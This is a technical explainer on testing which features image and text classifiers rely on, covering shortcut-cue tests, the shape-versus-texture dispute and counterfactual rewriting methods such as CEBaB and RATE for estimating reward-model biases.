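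Choosing the wrong condition can do harm. Veitch and colleagues trained classifiers on Amazon reviews, penalising breaches of one condition or the other, then measured how far the predicted probabilities moved when they swapped positive and negative adjectives. On data that called for the within-label condition, penalising breaches of the overall condition made the classifier more sensitive to the swaps. In another experiment, they altered the words "the" and "a" to carry an irrelevant signal. When they changed that signal, the correct penalty reduced label flips to 1.4%, while the wrong one reduced them to no lower than 2.8%.

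Neither condition helps when the correlation is complete, so the developer still needs constructed inputs. Among HappyFaces images with the label happy, the word never varies, so every classifier meets the within-label condition. No classifier that fits the labels can meet the overall condition, because it requires the same distribution of scores for HAPPY images and SAD images.

The definition also refers to the counterfactual about the world, which includes the consequences of a change. In an example from Veitch and colleagues, an enthusiastic reviewer writes a longer and more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. A predictor that uses length is then not invariant to sentiment, yet it would pass a test that replaced "great" with "bad" and left the length alone. Invariance is also not always desirable, since it can mean giving up information that would help everywhere.

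### A card-sorting test for networks

Psychologists use the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test to test whether people can switch sorting rules. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues borrowed the idea in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) to find out which of several confounded features a network relies on. In their training sets, every feature predicts the label perfectly. If class 1 is always small, class 2 always triangular and class 3 always blue, the network's label for a small blue triangle shows which feature it used.

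The test images cover every combination of feature values equally. The experimenters label the same images once by each feature and record the network's accuracy under each set of labels. A network scores 100% under the colour labels only if it always classifies by colour, and its accuracy under the labels for any other feature is then exactly 1/L, where L is the number of classes.

They trained three types of network, ten times each, on drawn shapes whose colour, scale, shape and orientation all matched the label. All three types relied most on colour, with an accuracy near 100%. Without colour, the networks relied most on scale. On photographs of faces, they relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. In *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) later trained 100 networks in the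 ordinary way on each kind of data. Every network trained on the shapes favoured colour, and every one trained on the faces favoured ethnicity.

The 2021 paper's explanation is that networks tend to use features that are simple to compute. The smallest network that could learn the colour labels had about 1,200 parameters, compared with 4,600 for scale and 17,600 for shape. Even a network with 273,000 parameters failed to learn the orientation labels.

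This test is good at identifying a dominant feature but less good at showing how much the other features matter. The expression-led and nearly even classifiers would both score 100% for expression and 50% for text. The scores researchers use to compare shape with texture have the same limitation.

### Features that nobody listed

On the face photographs, no single feature accounted for the networks' near-perfect accuracy on images like those in training. Scimeca and colleagues took this as a sign that the networks also used a feature that wasn't on the list. That may be right, but another possible explanation is that the networks took a majority vote of ethnicity, gender and age, which would label every matched photograph correctly and score only 75% for each feature.

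A double edit can help detect an unlisted feature that the edits don't change. Suppose the smiling faces in HappyFaces were also better lit. A developer could take a smiling face with HAPPY and change both the expression and the word. If only those two features affect the score, the edited image should score about the same as a collected image of an unsmiling face with SAD. If it scores much higher, either the lighting or something else is still raising the score, or the edits were faulty.

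An unlisted feature is harder to detect when the edit changes it too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by the colours of its walls, but rats have poor colour vision, and these were smelling the paint. Repainting the walls would have changed the smell as well as the colour, so it couldn't have exposed the mistake.

HappyFaces has a similar problem, because HAPPY has five letters and SAD has three. If word length has its own effect u on the score, the scores from all four cells determine b + u but not b, just as the labelled images determine a + b but not a. Other words would help, since JOY is as short as SAD and UPSET is as long as HAPPY. But a developer will try them only after thinking of length, and there will always be other features the developer hasn't considered.

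Some recent methods search for candidate features automatically. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) ask GPT-4 which objects and backgrounds tend to accompany a given object, then compare a model's answers on photographs with and without them. They found that Llama-3.2 recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes and 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. They aim for precision rather than completeness, and discard features that an object detector would struggle to find, such as sunlight.

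*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses computer-written captions to find things that are unusually common in the images a model ranks highest for a query. When face photographs were searched for "good", one model tended to rank smiling faces higher. This method can find associations that nobody anticipated, but not those involving things the captions leave out. Both methods also rely on collected photographs, which can differ in many ways at once, as photographs of a street and a warehouse do.

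Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, went further and checked suspected features with generated images. They built their benchmark, SpuriVerse, in five steps:

1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images, and it got 11,225 wrong.
2. GPT-4o then judged which errors came from a misleading feature, and picked out 1,717. Human annotators agreed on 194.
3. For each of these, GPT-4o wrote two scene descriptions with the same correct answer, one with the suspected feature and one without. For a question about the weather, both scenes might be sunny but only one would include an umbrella.
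4. The image generator Stable Diffusion made ten images from each description.
5. Yang and colleagues kept the feature if at least one of three models scored at least 30 percentage points lower on the images that included it. Of the 194 features, 124 passed.

More than a third of the explanations that had convinced both GPT-4o and the annotators therefore failed the test. Even so, the threshold is fairly lenient, because 30 points is only three images out of ten. A model with an even chance of getting each image right, with or without the feature, would reach it by luck about 13% of the time. If three such models made independent errors, at least one would reach it about a third of the time. Luck matters less for models that answer nearly everything correctly.

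Yang and colleagues then tested 15 models on the 124 original images. The best scored 37.9%, below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. The low scores are partly due to selection, since GPT-4o had got every one of these images wrong. On the generated images with the misleading feature, the best score was 51.5%, while on ordinary questions from the same sources the models scored between 64% and 85%.

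*Causal-HalBench* (2025) reports that some recent models were much more susceptible to changes of context than older models that they beat on general benchmarks. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compares 194 models and finds that the size and curation of the training data are the more reliable predictors of resistance to shortcuts.

SpuriVerse also has the problem of unlisted features. Its images with and without an umbrella are separate pictures, not two versions of one picture. If the generator tends to add wet pavement or a darker sky to pictures with umbrellas, their effect will be counted as the umbrella's. The annotators checked that the images matched their descriptions, but a one-sentence description leaves most of a picture unspecified. The list of features also starts from GPT-4o's errors, so it omits any feature that misleads other models but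 not GPT-4o.

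## Separating and balancing two cues: the dispute over shape and texture

A photograph of an elephant shows both the animal's outline and its skin texture, so a network that labels it correctly could be using either. Vision researchers call such features cues. Since 2018 they have argued over whether image classifiers rely more on shape or texture, and much of the argument is about whether one set of conflict images separates the two cues fairly.

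Most of the networks in this dispute are convolutional networks, which apply small filters at every position in an image. Many researchers assumed that these networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Some evidence already contradicted this, since the networks could recognise pictures with scrambled shapes and did badly on sketches. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, first tried removing texture. Networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and worse still on edge drawings. But the networks had trained on photographs, so they might have failed because drawings were unfamiliar. Geirhos and colleagues therefore made images that looked more like photographs and combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

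### How style transfer makes a conflict image

They used style transfer, which needs a content image, such as a cat, a style image, such as a close-up of elephant skin, and a network already trained to recognise objects. It has three steps:

1. Run the cat through the network and record how strongly each filter in a deep layer responds at each position. These responses represent the content.
2. Run the elephant skin through the network and, for several layers, compute the Gram matrix, $G_{ij}=\sum_p F_{ip}F_{jp}$, where $F_{ip}$ is the response of filter i at position p. The matrix records which filters tend to respond together. Because it sums over positions, it discards where they respond.
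3. Start from a noise image or a copy of the cat, and repeatedly adjust the pixels to reduce a weighted sum of two errors, the mismatch with the cat's responses and the mismatch with the elephant skin's Gram matrices.

The result keeps the cat's contours roughly in place and covers the whole picture, including the background, with something like elephant skin. The weights control how much of each source remains, but no setting guarantees that the two are equally visible.

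Geirhos and colleagues used 16 categories, including cat, car and bottle. They collected 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures. For animals, the texture was usually skin or fur. For the many manufactured objects with no distinctive surface, they used pictures of the object repeated many times, such as rows of bottles. They kept only source pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. They made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all. They left 80 of these out of the scoring because the shape and texture came from the same category.

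### The original result

Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions did not mention shape or texture and told them that there was no right answer. For the networks, the experimenters mapped ImageNet's 1,000 labels onto the same 16 categories. They scored people and networks by the shape-bias ratio:

$$B_{\text{shape}}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}$$

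Here N_shape is the number of answers that match the shape, and N_texture is the number that match the texture. Answers that match neither don't count.

| | Shape-bias ratio |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

A second group of people, told to ignore shape and pick the texture, still tended to pick the shape. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that networks trained on ImageNet, unlike people, classify objects by local texture rather than overall shape. They blamed the training data, not the networks' design. When they trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, the share of its shape-or-texture answers that matched the shape rose from 22% to 81%.

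The conclusion became a standard description of convolutional networks, and the method is still used. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) uses the same ratio, and *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) cites the 2018 result and adds a new set of images whose shape and texture conflict.

### One ratio, two counts

*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) reports that a ResNet-50 chose the shape label on 11.7% of the images and the texture label on 48.4%, which gives a ratio of 19.5%. The remaining answers, about 40%, matched neither cue and did not affect the ratio.

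*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of the problem. A model that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has a ratio of 80%, and so does a model that gets 80% and 20% right. The ratio shows which cue the model follows more often, but not how well it recognises either. It can also rise just because a model has become worse at recognising textures.

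Sometimes a higher ratio reflects better use of shape. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for longer on photographs with random colour changes, blur and noise, and cropped them less severely. Its ratio rose to 62.2%, but that figure alone doesn't show whether shape matches rose or texture matches fell. Shape matches more than tripled, to 38.3%, and texture matches halved, to 23.3%.

Training on repainted images may not have the same benefit. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, using pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square patches, which might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. To make a pair, a diffusion model predicts the noise for both arrangements at every step, and the program combines the two predictions so that the patches come to fit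 both animals.

A model earns credit only if it labels both pictures correctly. A model that responds only to which patches are present, and not to their arrangement, must give both pictures the same label, so it can't earn credit. With nine categories, guessing earns credit about once in 81 attempts. Training on repainted images greatly raised the shape-bias ratio but had little or no effect on this score. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist tiny pixel changes chosen to fool it, had the same result.

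The anagrams separate the cues better than style transfer does, because the patches in each pair are identical. They also revealed differences that don't show up in ordinary accuracy, since two models with ImageNet accuracies of 75% and 76% scored 78% and 24%, respectively, on the anagrams. However, the test measures only whether a model can use the arrangement of parts, so a model that also relies heavily on texture can still score high.

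### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, rejected the 2018 conclusion. They had three objections to the experiment:

- The texture cues also carried colour and pieces of shape.
- Style transfer spread the texture over the background, giving it more of the image than the shape had.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the objects' outlines, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

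They also objected to forcing a choice between shape and texture, since texture may determine the classifier's answer only because it is more conspicuous. They therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained.

They disrupted shape by cutting each photograph into a grid and shuffling the squares. A 3 × 3 grid mainly disrupted the overall outline, which they called global shape, and a 6 × 6 grid also broke up the parts, or local shape. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to grey. They tested 12 networks and 20 people on 800 photographs from 16 categories. This time people chose from written category names and could say that an image was unclear.

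The table shows accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals.

| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture filter | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

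Burgert and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. When they suppressed two of the three cues at once, networks did best with only shape left, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour.

They then trained ResNet-50 networks on other kinds of image. On medical images, removing colour tended to reduce performance the most, except on chest X-rays, which are already grey. Networks trained on satellite and aerial images depended more on texture than those trained on photographs or medical images, probably because surface patterns distinguish places such as fields and residential areas. It would therefore be misleading to claim that convolutional networks in general prefer either shape or texture.

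The main comparison also has a problem, because the alterations were not equally strong. Burgert and colleagues found that the filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. A network that relied equally on shape and texture would probably lose more accuracy from the shuffle. With the milder 3 × 3 shuffle, the ResNet-50 with basic training lost slightly less accuracy than with the filter.

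Shuffling also adds straight lines where the squares meet. To check their effect, Burgert and colleagues laid the lines from an 8 × 8 shuffle over unshuffled photographs. The lines alone reduced the basic ResNet-50 to 54% of its original accuracy, and the full shuffle reduced it to 7%. So the lines can't explain the whole loss, but they may explain about half of it. The lines also interrupt some contours, so this control doesn't fully separate the effect of adding lines from the effect of breaking contours.

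Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to match the strengths. They described every image by a fixed set of measurements that didn't come from any of the networks under test. For each alteration, they computed J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, and defined the damage as

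$$\text{SDI}=1-\frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

A value of 0 means that the categories are as easy to tell apart as before. They then compared blur, which reduces texture, with warping, which disrupts shape. At similar levels of damage, all five of their convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blur. This is evidence that the networks relied more on texture than on shape, the opposite of Burgert and colleagues' result.

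Matching the strengths may not be the only reason for the reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also changed the alterations. They replaced the shuffle with warping, which leaves no grid lines, and the edge-preserving filter with ordinary blur, which also degrades contours. Before they used the damage index, they ran a pilot test with each alteration at one fixed setting, and the performance of four of the five networks already dropped more with blur than with warping. The index also depends on which measurements go into it. It therefore remains unclear which cue these networks rely on more in ordinary photographs.

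### Kim and colleagues' case against the images

Kim and colleagues examined the 1,280 images and found that style transfer had not separated the cues cleanly. If the content image supplies shape, networks should find the same categories easy in the conflict images as in silhouettes and edge drawings. But their success on the shape cue was related mainly to their success on edge drawings, and not to their success on silhouettes. Success on the texture cue was also correlated with success on pure shape images, which suggests that the textures contained some shape information. The rows of bottles are a likely source, because they contain bottle outlines.

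The strength of the cues also varied from image to image. In one image, an elephant texture makes a keyboard unrecognisable, and in another, a clock texture hides a bear. Geirhos and colleagues had checked that networks recognised the source pictures, but a clear source picture can become unrecognisable after blending. They noted in 2018 that many of the blended images seemed hard for both people and networks.

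Kim and colleagues' last objection is that restricting the labels used in scoring can credit a network with recognising a cue that it may not have recognised. Suppose a network's first three choices for an image are, in order, rabbit, cat and dog. If the scoring allows only cat and dog, the answer will count as cat.

Kim and colleagues built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, with 6,000 images from 20 categories. Ten categories have distinctive shapes, such as hourglass, and ten have distinctive textures, such as strawberry. A program makes each shape image by isolating the object, blurring its interior, and drawing its contours in white on black. It makes each texture image by cutting patches from inside the object and rearranging them. The researchers then discarded images that didn't show the intended cue clearly.

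The table compares the two sets. Network accuracy is the average for convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, where an answer counts as correct only if the network's first choice among all the labels is right. Agreement is Fleiss' kappa, which measures how consistently people label the same images. A kappa of 0 is the level expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

| | Old images, shape | Old images, texture | New images, shape | New images, texture |
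|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network accuracy | 4% | 21% | 46% | 63% |
| Human accuracy | 78% | 42% | 99% | 87% |
| Human agreement | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.80 |

About three-quarters of the networks' first choices on the old images matched neither cue, and people often couldn't identify the texture even when asked to. When Kim and colleagues restricted the labels, the networks' accuracy rose to 20% for shape and 30% for texture.

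REFINED-BIAS also replaces the ratio with two separate scores. For each image, a network scores 1 divided by the rank it gives the right label, so first place earns 1 and second place earns 1/2. Its shape sensitivity is its average score on the shape images, and its texture sensitivity is its average score on the texture images. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.56 for shape and 0.57 for texture. Under the strongest version of one kind of adversarial training, a ResNet-50's ratio on the old images rose from 22% to 74%, but its shape sensitivity fell to 0.43. This is further evidence that the ratio can rise without better shape recognition.

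The new images are clearer, partly because Kim and colleagues chose categories that are easy to recognise by one cue. The near-equal scores for ResNet-50 therefore mean it recognises the outlines of things like hourglasses about as well as the surfaces of things like strawberries. They don't show which cue it uses for an elephant, which has both a distinctive outline and a distinctive skin. Different categories could shift the balance. When Kim and colleagues tried less distinctive categories, most of the differences they had found between training methods were no longer statistically significant.

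REFINED-BIAS also contains no conflict inputs, since each image shows only one cue. Kim and colleagues argue that a preference is easier to interpret if the network can recognise each cue by itself. That's reasonable, but a network could recognise both cues equally well alone and still follow texture whenever they conflict. Testing for this requires images that combine the two cues.

### What remains of the original claim

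These faults weaken the evidence for the 2018 conclusion but don't show that it is false. The narrowest version of the claim has held up. On these images, the older convolutional networks chose the texture label more often than the shape label. When Kim and colleagues rescored 14 convolutional networks using all the labels, texture's share of the matching answers rose in 13 of them, so restricting the labels did not create that result.

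The difference between people and networks has also partly held up. On the same images, Kim and colleagues' participants identified shapes more often than textures, while the networks did the reverse. Making one cue too strong for everyone would not produce opposite results. But the method may still make texture easier for networks to recognise than for people, because style transfer defines texture by the responses of a similar network. An image can match those responses closely and still not look much like elephant skin to a person.

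The original paper gives some support to Burgert and colleagues' point about the background. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues filled an object's silhouette with another object's texture and left the background white. People still favoured shape, and the networks' bias towards texture was weaker than before. Some of the networks' original bias may therefore have come from texture in the background, although the filled silhouettes also lacked the object's internal contours.

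The evidence does not support the stronger claim that convolutional networks are texture-biased by nature. Burgert and colleagues direct much of their criticism at this claim, but Geirhos and colleagues had already attributed the bias to training data. Hermann and colleagues showed that two standard networks could learn to label conflict images by shape. In a test with large letters made up of small ones, the networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

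The result also does not necessarily hold for newer models. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) studied transformers, which split an image into patches and combine information across them. A simple classifier using a transformer's internal responses could still tell objects from background after the experimenters replaced the textures at random. Shape was therefore enough for that task, although the models may also use texture.

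### Conditions for a fair conflict test

The dispute suggests four conditions for any test that sets two features against each other.

The cues must be separable, so that the image maker can change one without changing the other. The best evidence of this comes from how the images are built, as with the anagrams, where the patches are the same by construction. Otherwise, the maker can show each cue alone and check whether people or networks can guess the other cue from it. A texture made of rows of bottles would fail this check because it also shows the shape of a bottle.

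The cues must also be matched in strength, because which feature the classifier follows depends on how strongly each is presented. Suppose the expression-led HappyFaces classifier from the previous section gives a smile a pull of 2 and the word a pull of 1, and the word's pull grows in proportion to the size of its letters. Once the letters are more than twice their original size, the classifier follows the word in every conflict, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

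Matching the two cues by the accuracy of the classifier under test would be a mistake. If the classifier is much more accurate on words than on faces, shrinking the words until it does equally well on both would hide the preference that the developer wants to measure. The standard has to come from elsewhere, such as human accuracy or a fixed measure like Jiang and colleagues'. The developer can also vary the strength of each cue and report where the classifier's answer changes, which avoids choosing a single fair setting.

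People must be able to recognise both cues in the finished image. Otherwise the labels "cat shape" and "elephant texture" describe the source pictures rather than the image the classifier receives. Discarding unclear images is acceptable, but the conclusion then applies only to the kinds of images and categories that remain.

Finally, the developer should allow every label the classifier can normally give, and report how often its answers match the first cue, the second cue and neither. This is harder with only two labels. The HappyFaces classifier has to answer happy or sad even if it can't make out the face or the word, so every answer to a conflict input will match one of them. Before counting those matches, the developer should test it on faces without words and words without faces to check that it can recognise each cue.

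## Rewritten text and changes beyond the target

Changing one feature of a text often changes others, even though a program can list every word that differs between the two versions. A feature such as "this review is favourable" usually depends on many words, and those words also affect the length, the tone and how careful the writer sounds. The feature that the editor means to change is the target feature, and every other change is off-target.

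### Ways to rewrite a text

Word substitution replaces words from a fixed list, such as "great" with "terrible". It leaves all other words alone, so it can't change a complaint like "we waited an hour for our soup", which contains no listed word. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, note that keyword methods have limited coverage and carry over poorly to other languages. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, describes a more flexible version in which a language model suggests replacements for phrases and a program applies them by exact match. To remove a negation from a product review, for example, the model might suggest replacing "doesn't work" with "fails".

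People can also do the rewriting, which is accurate but expensive. Researchers use the rewritten texts to train classifiers as well as to test them. Another option is to train a separate model to do the rewriting. Reber and colleagues cite Polyjuice, a 2021 system that produces varied counterfactual texts this way.

The easiest method now is to instruct a general language model. Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to make a response positive or negative "but change *nothing* else". Other instructions are much stricter. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tells a model to overstate a scientific sentence without changing the facts or register, and to keep the length within a set percentage of the original. If the edit shortens the sentence, the model has to add words elsewhere, so controlling length forces a second edit. The answer template also includes a line confirming that the facts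 are intact, which is already set to "true".

Instructions like these don't prevent off-target changes. The rewrites that Reber and colleagues print include these:

- GPT-4o corrected typos when they had only asked it to change a review's first letter.
- To make "My girlfriend" start with a vowel, it wrote "An ex-girlfriend".
- When it lengthened a rough list of the advantages of "ssd's", it also corrected the spelling and tidied the layout.
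- A neutral question about folding clothes became one about folding them so that they are "annoyingly the same size", because the question had no sentiment to reverse.

### Restaurant reviews that people rewrote

Researchers need a reference to check whether a rewriting method gives the right concept effect. To build one for *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) took 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid crowdworkers to change what each said about the food, service, ambience or noise, and keep everything else the same. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter". This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five people labelled each text as positive, negative or silent on each aspect, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars.

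Anyone can use these pairs to measure the effects of concepts on a classifier. The star ratings also show how much the same edits changed people's judgements. The table compares the effects on people with those on a classifier built on the language model BERT, for edits from negative to positive.

| Aspect | Average change in people's ratings | Average change in the classifier's ratings |
|---|---|---|
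| Food | 1.84 stars | 1.90 stars |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambience | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two sets of effects well aligned. Even so, the classifier seems to give service and ambience too much weight.

In 99% of the edits, most labellers agreed that the aspect now had the requested value. This is strong evidence that the target changed, but weaker evidence about the rest of the text, because nobody labelled features such as politeness or length. The edits were often large, with sizes clustered around 0.28 and 0.77 on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (a complete rewrite).

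Abraham and colleagues then tested methods that try to predict these effects without seeing the human edits. A simple baseline did best overall. It looked for another real review with the aspect labels the edited review was supposed to have, and compared the classifier's outputs on that review and the original.

### How closely language models match the human edits

A year later, Gat and colleagues asked ChatGPT to make the same kinds of edit. Their prompt named the aspect to change and those to hold fixed. For five classifiers and 24 kinds of change, they measured how far the effect of ChatGPT's edit was from that of the human edit. This error averaged 0.32 with instructions alone and 0.30 with three examples in the prompt. A much smaller model trained on CEBaB's human edits did slightly better, at 0.28. The best method of matching each review to another real one had an error of 0.52, and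 picking a random review with the right value of the target had an error of 0.66.

Language models seemed to be good rewriters on this test, but a low error means only that a model's edit and a person's edit had similar effects on the classifier. If both edits make a review more polite when they make its description of the service more positive, the comparison won't detect the added politeness.

Toker and colleagues replaced the human edits with texts generated from a known causal model, and the ranking reversed. Rewriting by a language model had an average error of 0.55, compared with 0.34 for the best matching method. They suggest that language models did well on CEBaB because the models can closely imitate how people edit short, simple texts.

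This result is weaker evidence against using rewriting to test a classifier than it may seem, because the rewriter also had to guess the consequences of each change, and a developer testing a classifier wants to hold those consequences fixed. The reversal does show that agreement with human editors does not guarantee agreement with another standard.

### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues accept that rewrites will contain off-target changes and try to cancel their effects. Their method, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator (RATE), appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. They designed it for reward models, which score language models' answers, but it works for any classifier with a numerical output.

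Let R(y) be the score of text y, and let w be 1 if the text has the target feature and 0 if it lacks it. The naive estimator is the same plain comparison that overstated the effect of colour in the drawings of bars:

$$\hat\tau_{\text{naive}}=\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w_i=1}R(y_i)-\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w_i=0}R(y_i)$$

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of texts with and without the feature. If texts with the feature also tend to have more typos, this estimate includes the effect of the typos.

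Now write Re(y, w) for a rewrite of y that gives the feature the value w. The single-rewrite estimator compares each text with its own rewrite and averages the differences:

$$\tilde\delta_i=\begin{cases}R(y_i)-R(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,0)) & \text{if } w_i=1\\ R(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,1))-R(y_i) & \text{if } w_i=0\end{cases}$$

This still compares a text that the model has rewritten with one that it hasn't. RATE therefore rewrites the rewrite, restoring the original value of the feature, and compares the two rewritten texts:

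$$\delta_i=\begin{cases}R(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,0),1))-R(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,0)) & \text{if } w_i=1\\ R(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,1))-R(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,1),0)) & \text{if } w_i=0\end{cases}$$

In one test by Reber and colleagues, the target feature was whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should make almost no difference to its score. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel.

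| Version | Opening words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "It wsa great to see smoe" | −7.6 |
| Rewritten to start with a consonant | "Great to see some" | −5.6 |
| Rewritten again to start with a vowel | "It was great to see some" | −5.6 |

The single-rewrite estimate of the effect of starting with a vowel is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0. This two-point difference comes from the typos, which GPT-4o removed when it rewrote the text. The double-rewrite estimate is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, because neither rewritten version has typos.

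The invented break-up also cancelled out, because the second rewrite began "My ex-girlfriend" and so both rewritten texts contained it. Their scores differed by only 0.1. The principle of processing both sides of a comparison alike applies to images too.

### When the errors do not cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that the double-rewrite estimate is correct on average if the off-target changes come from the same distribution whichever way the model rewrites the feature, and if their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of everything else.

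To see why this is enough, write the score as A(w, z) + B(ξ), where z stands for features that the rewriter never alters and ξ for off-target features that it may alter. For a text that has the target feature, the double-rewrite difference is

$$[A(1,z)+B(\xi_2)]-[A(0,z)+B(\xi_1)]$$

where ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the values after one and two rewrites. If they come from the same distribution, the B terms cancel on average and leave A(1, z) − A(0, z), the effect of the target feature. They need not cancel for any single text.

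The direction of a rewrite can matter. Suppose a reward model's score doesn't depend on sentiment but rises by one point if the text has an exclamation mark, and the rewriter adds an exclamation mark whenever it makes a text positive and removes it whenever it makes a text negative. The double-rewrite estimate of the effect of sentiment is 1, when the true effect is 0. Something like this can happen in practice. When two language models reread the negation edits that had passed Klein's checks, they flagged 12% to 22% as broken or as changing the opinion, its strength or a fact. Most of these edits added a negation.

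The additivity assumption fails if an off-target feature changes how much the target matters. Suppose a reward model gives clean text 1 point for praise and −1 for criticism, but gives any text with typos −2, whatever its sentiment. If all the original texts have typos and the rewriter always corrects them, the double-rewrite estimate is 2. That is the correct effect of sentiment in clean text, but changing only the sentiment of the original texts would not change their scores.

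Errors can also build up when a text is rewritten twice. Suppose the rewriter cuts a tenth of the words each time, whether it is adding or removing the target feature, and the reward model gives 0.1 points per word. A 100-word text shrinks to 90 words and then to 81, so the second rewrite scores 0.9 points lower than the first. This produces a false effect of −0.9 for texts that started with the feature and +0.9 for those that started without it. These errors cancel in the overall average if the two groups are the same size, but the separate average for each group is wrong. Correcting typos doesn't build up this way, because the second rewrite has no typos left to correct.

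Reber and colleagues also use the second rewrite as a check. If the rewriter changes only the target, scores should return to their original distribution after two rewrites. They didn't for a set of chatbot responses rewritten for sentiment, so the rewriter must have changed something else that affected the score. As with reversible image edits, passing this check doesn't guarantee that only the target changed, because a rewriter could add exclamation marks in one rewrite and remove them in the other.

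### Typos, length and real reward models

In the full typo experiment, Reber and colleagues varied the share of misspelled words in reviews that started with a vowel. As that share rose, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

They then measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier. This effect should also be close to zero. They selected sets of film reviews in which length and sentiment were unrelated at first and then steadily more correlated. In the last set, every favourable review was long and every unfavourable one was short, a correlation as complete as in HappyFaces. The naive estimate followed the correlation closely. The single-rewrite estimate was near zero but drifted downwards, and the double-rewrite estimate stayed flat.

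On several leading reward models, RATE gave much smaller effects for length than the naive estimator did. Many researchers believe that reward models favour long answers, but Reber and colleagues conclude that this "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. One of the models was a revision of another, intended to correct several biases, including length. The RATE estimates suggest that the revision improved less than it appeared to and may have started to penalise complexity.

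The paper prints scores from the reward model ArmoRM for eight randomly chosen answers, which illustrate how rewriting twice changes the estimate. With a single rewrite, the longer version scores higher in all eight cases, by about 0.019 on average. With a double rewrite, the shorter version scores higher in three cases, and the average difference is about 0.002. Eight answers are far too few to measure a bias, but they show that much of the apparent preference for length can come from tidier writing.

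RATE's assumption about direction is also doubtful for length, because a model has to add content to lengthen an answer and choose what to drop to shorten one. The true effect of length on these reward models' scores is also unknown. The evidence that naive comparisons overstate length bias is therefore stronger than the evidence that the remaining bias is small.

### Measures of rewrite quality

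Most evaluations of rewrites check whether the target changed, whether other listed features stayed the same, how much of the text changed and whether the result reads well. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports all four, and counts an edit as valid only if the target aspect's sentiment flips and every other aspect's sentiment stays the same. Most of its quality scores cover only the edits that passed a filter, so readers need to know what share passed to interpret them.

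The size of an edit doesn't reliably show whether it changed only the target feature. CEBaB's human editors sometimes had to replace most of a review to change one aspect, while changing "girlfriend" to "ex-girlfriend" takes only a few characters. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) also measures the share of a model's edits that fall on words people had marked as evidence for the label. This can reveal edits in the wrong place, but an edit in the right place may still change more than the target feature.

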